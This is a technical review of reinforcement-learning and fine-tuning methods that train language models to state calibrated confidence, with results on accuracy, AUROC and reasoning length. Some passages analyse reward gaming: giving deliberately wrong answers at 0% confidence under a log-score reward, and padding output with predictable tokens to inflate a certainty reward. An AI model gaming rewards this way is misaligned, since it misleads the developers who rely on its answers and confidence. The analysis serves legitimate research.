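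Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some or all of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. Training only for correctness raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the model's stated confidence afterwards had an AUROC of 0.50 and a calibration error of 0.37. A model that claimed 100% confidence in every answer would get these figures, because 37% of the answers were wrong. *CALIBER* reports the same pattern for another model of similar size, with 78.9% accuracy, a calibration error of 0.211 and an AUROC of 0.502.

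### A reward for honest percentages

A scoring rule assigns a score to a stated probability once the outcome is known. The rule is called proper if stating the true probability gives the best expected score. Damani, Puri and colleagues build one into the reward, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). If *a* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and *c* is the stated confidence, the reward is

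$$R=a-(c-a)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score of a single answer. At 80% confidence, a right answer earns 1 − 0.04, or 0.96, and a wrong one loses 0.64. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p\,\big[1-(1-c)^2\big]-(1-p)\,c^2=p^2-(c-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on the stated confidence, and it is zero when *c* equals *p*. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% earns 0.36 on average, stating 80% earns 0.32, and stating 100% earns 0.20.

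A model could also be perfectly calibrated by giving a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence. That gets a reward of 0, while an honest answer with any chance of being right gets *p*² on average, so the model still does best with the answer most likely to be right. This result depends on the scoring rule. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalties have no upper limit. If it replaced the Brier term, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would get 0.5 − 0.69, or −0.19, on average. A deliberately wrong answer would get a higher reward than any honest answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right.

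The model trained with RLCR had an accuracy of 62.1%, close to the 63.0% from correctness-only training, and a calibration error of 0.03. On six other question sets, its calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after correctness-only training.

The improvement in ranking was smaller. On the training task, RLCR's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.69, while the average probability of the answer's tokens from the correctness-only model had an AUROC of 0.72 without any confidence training. Someone tuning a threshold for that task alone could have used the token probabilities. On the other six sets, RLCR's confidence ranked answers better than the token probabilities did, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60.

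*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward, written in a different form, on factual questions. Calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%. The trained model's percentages also helped separate right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.166, while a model that stated 36% for every answer would also have had a small calibration error but a Brier score of 0.23.

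It is unclear whether the extra term reduces accuracy. Fan and colleagues measured 68.2% accuracy on math with RLCR and 70.6% with correctness-only training, while *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports 65.3% with RLCR and 64.2% with correctness-only training. The formula weakens the incentive to improve on hard questions. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% increases *p*² by 0.03, while raising it from 80% to 90% increases it by 0.17. With a plain correctness reward, the increase is 0.10 in both cases.

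### Improvements on RLCR

RLCR compares each percentage with the outcome of a single attempt. That outcome is a suitable target once the model has answered, but before it starts reasoning, the model can only estimate how often it would solve the problem. CALIBER therefore has the model give one percentage before reasoning and another after answering. Suppose the model solves a problem in six of eight attempts. The target for the first percentage is 75% in all eight attempts, while the target for the second is 100% in the six successful attempts and 0% in the other two.

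The researchers tested this matching by swapping the two targets. On math, the swapped 7-billion-parameter model was about as well calibrated as the original, with a calibration error of 0.024 compared with 0.028. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, swapping raised the error from 0.296 to 0.529. Even 0.296 is poor for a model that answered only 5% of those questions correctly. Outside math, this model's confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points during reasoning when its answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

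The first percentage estimates *q* in the continue-or-stop rule before the model starts reasoning. It could help a system identify hopeless questions, but working out how much the reasoning adds also requires the model's chance of being right without it.

CalibSFT, the method in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors*, addresses models' tendency to state the same few high confidence values. In three models, fewer than 5% of responses had a stated confidence below 50%. Reinforcement learning can only reward values that the model states, so if it states 40% once in a thousand attempts, training will seldom reinforce that value, even on questions where it would be the right confidence. After RLCR training, Qwen3-8B still stated one of its three most common confidence values in 68% of its answers to math problems.

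CalibSFT adds a stage of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question 50 times, and the target certainty for each attempt is the average of its outcome and the success rate on the question. If 30 of the 50 attempts succeed, the target is 80% for a right attempt and 30% for a wrong one, which averages 60% over the 50 attempts. CalibSFT then selects equal numbers of examples for every target value, because 61% of the raw targets were exactly 0 or 100%. The model learns to report percentages from all the selected attempts but learns to imitate the reasoning only from the right ones.

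Adding this stage lowered average calibration error and raised average AUROC for all five reinforcement-learning methods tested, on both math and general questions. After CalibSFT and RLCR, the model effectively used 49 different certainty values on math instead of 7.

Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, ends each response with a slot for one of two reserved tokens, which stand for high and low confidence, instead of a written percentage. The confidence is the probability of the "high" token divided by the sum of both tokens' probabilities, much as in P(True). If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.2, the confidence is 0.75. Training can directly calculate how each of the model's weights affects this number and adjust the weights to reduce the error. With a percentage that the model samples as text, training has to rely on trial and error.

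CREDO also uses the model's confidence to improve its answers. When training the model to answer, it gives more weight to attempts whose outcome conflicts with that confidence, such as a correct answer at 20% confidence. Without this weighting, accuracy on math fell from 75.3% to 72.1%.

All three methods have results against RLCR on math. The figures are comparable only within a row, because the models and problems differ.

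| Method | Accuracy, RLCR → new method (%) | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CALIBER, 7B model | 78.6 → 78.0 | 0.092 → 0.028 | 0.753 → 0.806 |
| CALIBER, 30B model | 82.6 → 81.7 | 0.029 → 0.022 | 0.807 → 0.797 |
| CalibSFT before RLCR, Qwen3-8B | 65.3 → 67.2 | 0.145 → 0.086 | 0.824 → 0.863 |
| CREDO, Qwen3-8B | 68.2 → 75.3 | 0.167 → 0.094 | 0.837 → 0.933 |

CREDO's large gain in AUROC comes from a single training run, and part of it is due to how the confidence is read. Fan and colleagues also calculated the correctness-only model's expected percentage from the probabilities of the digits, instead of using the digits it wrote. This raised its AUROC from 0.820 to 0.886 without further training. A probe, which is a small classifier, trained alongside that kind of model reached 0.902, with a calibration error of 0.106. A probe could therefore provide most of CREDO's improvement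 in the certainty signal, but not its higher accuracy. CREDO and the probe both require access to the model's internals, whereas anyone can read the percentages from CALIBER or CalibSFT.

### Learning to predict confidence shortens the reasoning

These methods train models to predict whether they are right. Hosseini and colleagues used a method called ConfSFT, which works in rounds, to train models to predict their confidence in their trial answers. They found that the models then reasoned for less time.

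1. The model writes eight ordinary traces for each of about 87 problems from past AIME competitions.
2. At up to 32 "Wait"s in each trace, the system forces a trial answer and computes its confidence from the token probabilities.
3. The system cuts the trace at that point and adds a fixed sentence that rates the current answer on a scale from 0% to 100%. The sentence ends with the computed figure, rounded up to an even percentage.
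4. Training adjusts the model to predict the percentage. The problem, the reasoning and the rest of the added sentence serve only as context.
5. The updated model starts the next round with new problems.

The procedure uses no answer key, and the training objective doesn't favor short traces. After training, the model runs normally, without anyone asking for its confidence or interrupting it, and it doesn't write percentages in its reasoning.

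The table shows averages over five sets of math, science and coding questions.

| Model | Accuracy before (%) | Change, with 95% interval (points) | Tokens saved (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-8B | 64.1 | +1.1 ± 1.0 | 11.1 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 60.8 | −0.7 ± 0.8 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.4 | 0.0 ± 1.2 | 19.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 71.4 | −0.6 ± 1.1 | 11.1 |

No model's average accuracy dropped significantly. On individual sets, 3 of the 20 results dropped by more than the 95% interval, while chance alone would produce about 1 such drop in 40 results. Two of the three were on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, where Qwen lost 1.9 points and GPT-OSS lost 2.9. A small loss on hard coding tasks is therefore likely.

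ConfSFT's savings are modest compared with DEER's 55% on Qwen3-4B, but DEER lost almost 20 points of accuracy in the same tests. ConfSFT also did at least as well as methods designed for brevity. Training Qwen on its own concise solutions saved 17.2%, but the same approach saved nothing on Gemma.

Any further training might change how long a model reasons, so Hosseini and colleagues repeated the procedure with other targets. The table shows the change in tokens used on AIME problems.

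| What the model learned to predict | Gemma-4-E2B | Nemotron-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Its trial-answer confidence | −11.7% | −9.7% |
| The same percentages, shuffled among the examples | −0.1% | +4.0% |
| How much of the trace was complete | −7.3% | +1.3% |
| Whether the trial answer was right | +5.9% | −2.9% |

The saving disappeared when the same percentages were shuffled to the wrong moments. This comparison is clean on Gemma, but on Nemotron the shuffled version had two rounds of training and ConfSFT had four, so the difference could partly reflect the amount of training. Predicting progress through the trace produced more than half of the saving on Gemma, but accuracy fell by 2.2 points.

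Oddly, training the model to predict whether its trial answer was right worked much worse than training it to predict its confidence in that answer. This may be because confidence in the trial answer is more closely related to whether the answer will change than to whether it is right. Once the answer has stopped changing, more reasoning is wasted even if the answer is wrong. A model that recognizes this may finish sooner, although the experiments don't show how learning to predict a number affects the reasoning. The shares of the trace spent on planning, exploring, verifying and other steps changed little, so ConfSFT doesn't seem to work by suppressing one activity, such as checking.

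ConfSFT does not expose confident errors, because its targets come from the model's own probabilities. A wrong trial answer with a probability of 0.98 becomes a training example labeled 98%.

### What trained confidence tracks on unfamiliar questions

Training on real outcomes should in principle teach a model about its confident errors. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tested this in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* by fine-tuning ten small models, each with a probe, to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. The test questions covered topics that were not in the training set.

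With multiple choice, accuracy and consistency are easy to separate. Accuracy on a question is the probability that the model gives the right option. Consistency measures how concentrated its probabilities are, whichever option they favor. With *M* options and entropy *H*, it is

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{H}{\log M}$$

Suppose a model gives one of four options a probability of 97% and each of the others 1%. The model's consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favored option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

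On arithmetic, where the test topics closely resembled the training topics, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5-9B correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84). On unseen medical topics, it correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model greatly overestimated its accuracy on many medical questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of guessing, although its real accuracy was often lower.

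When models trained on arithmetic answered science or medical questions, their confidence also switched to tracking consistency instead of accuracy. Across all the test questions, this shift was stronger the further a question was from the training data. Yax and colleagues interpret this as two kinds of learning: a model learns early in training to read how concentrated its own beliefs are, which it can do on any question, but it learns which topics it gets wrong only by seeing its results on similar questions, as an outside observer would.

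Calibration training may therefore make a model's percentages more reasonable on new subjects without revealing its confident errors. Such errors can be common. On the 22,267 questions in *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), Mistral-7B made 63 confident errors before post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into an assistant, and 1,630 in its released form. Across the post-trained models in the study, 68.4% of confident errors came back identically when the researchers sampled ten more answers, so checking whether the answers agreed would not have exposed them.

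Yax and colleagues studied models with at most about 14 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning and gave their confidence before answering. A reasoning trace might reveal a contradiction that a model missed at first. But the error that CALIBER still shows on SimpleQA after reasoning fits the same pattern.

### When certainty itself is the reward

Scoring rules reward a match between confidence and outcome. In 2025 several groups instead tried rewarding certainty itself, measured as high self-certainty or low entropy. This requires no answer key, which makes it attractive for tasks where answers can't be checked automatically.

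Rewarding a model for certainty can raise its accuracy while making its certainty useless for deciding when to stop reasoning, because the reward makes the most common answer to each question even more common. Suppose a model's most common answer has a probability of 90%, 80%, 70% and 60% on four questions, and this answer is right on the first three. On the fourth, the right answer has the remaining 40%. The model is right 70% of the time on average, and its certainty is lowest on the one question where its most common answer is wrong, so the AUROC is 1. If training continues until the most common answer to every question has a probability of 100%, accuracy rises to 75%. But the model's certainty is then the same on all four questions, so the AUROC falls to 0.5.

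In practice one network answers all the questions, and developers can stop training before it reaches that extreme. A model could also raise its reward without changing any answer by writing more digits, symbols and predictable phrases, which have higher token-level certainty. Either way, a threshold set before such training would no longer apply afterwards.

Tying the confidence signal to real outcomes reduces inflation. Fan and colleagues describe LaSeR, a 2025 method that trains a score from the model's last token to match the answer checker's verdicts, then uses that score as part of the reward. CREDO uses confidence only to adjust how much the model learns from each attempt, while correctness still determines which attempts are reinforced. ConfSFT rewards the model for predicting its confidence, so raising that confidence brings no benefit in itself. After ConfSFT training, the models'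 predictions covered a wider range than before, whereas inflation would have narrowed it.

### Better calibration and better use of compute

The clearest practical benefit so far is deciding which answers to accept. When Fan and colleagues kept only the half of the math answers with the highest confidence, 98.6% were right with CREDO, 95.2% with RLCR and 92.7% with correctness-only training. CREDO's confidence also allowed 372 thresholds, compared with 15 for RLCR, so a user could set the share of accepted answers much more precisely. On code, CREDO's advantage over the best competing method was within the margin of error.

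Guo and colleagues used a model's uncertainty to decide when to spend more effort by searching for documents. They trained the model to write a special marker during its reasoning whenever it was unsure. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and earned 0 with it. Under these rewards, writing the marker earns more on average when the chance of being right is below 57%. A probe of the model's activations at the marker then determined whether to search. The system triggered a search for 576 of 653 wrong answers (88%), compared with 128 of 848 (15%) before training, though searching would not have corrected all of these errors. Of the trained system's searches, 83% were for wrong answers.

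The evidence that training helps with sampling is weaker. In the tests of Self-Calibration, weighting the votes by the untrained model's confidence worked almost as well as weighting them by the trained model's.

For reasoning tokens, ConfSFT comes closest to a direct test, but it saves tokens by changing how the model reasons, without any rule based on confidence. None of these experiments applied the same stopping rule to a model before and after calibration training and compared accuracy with equal compute. Such a test could well show only a small gain, because a threshold tuned on past answers already compensates for poor calibration, and most of the training targets concern whether an answer is right, not whether further reasoning would improve it. The *U* that Hosseini and colleagues measured at each "Wait" would be a more suitable target, though computing it requires an answer key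 and a finished trace for every example.
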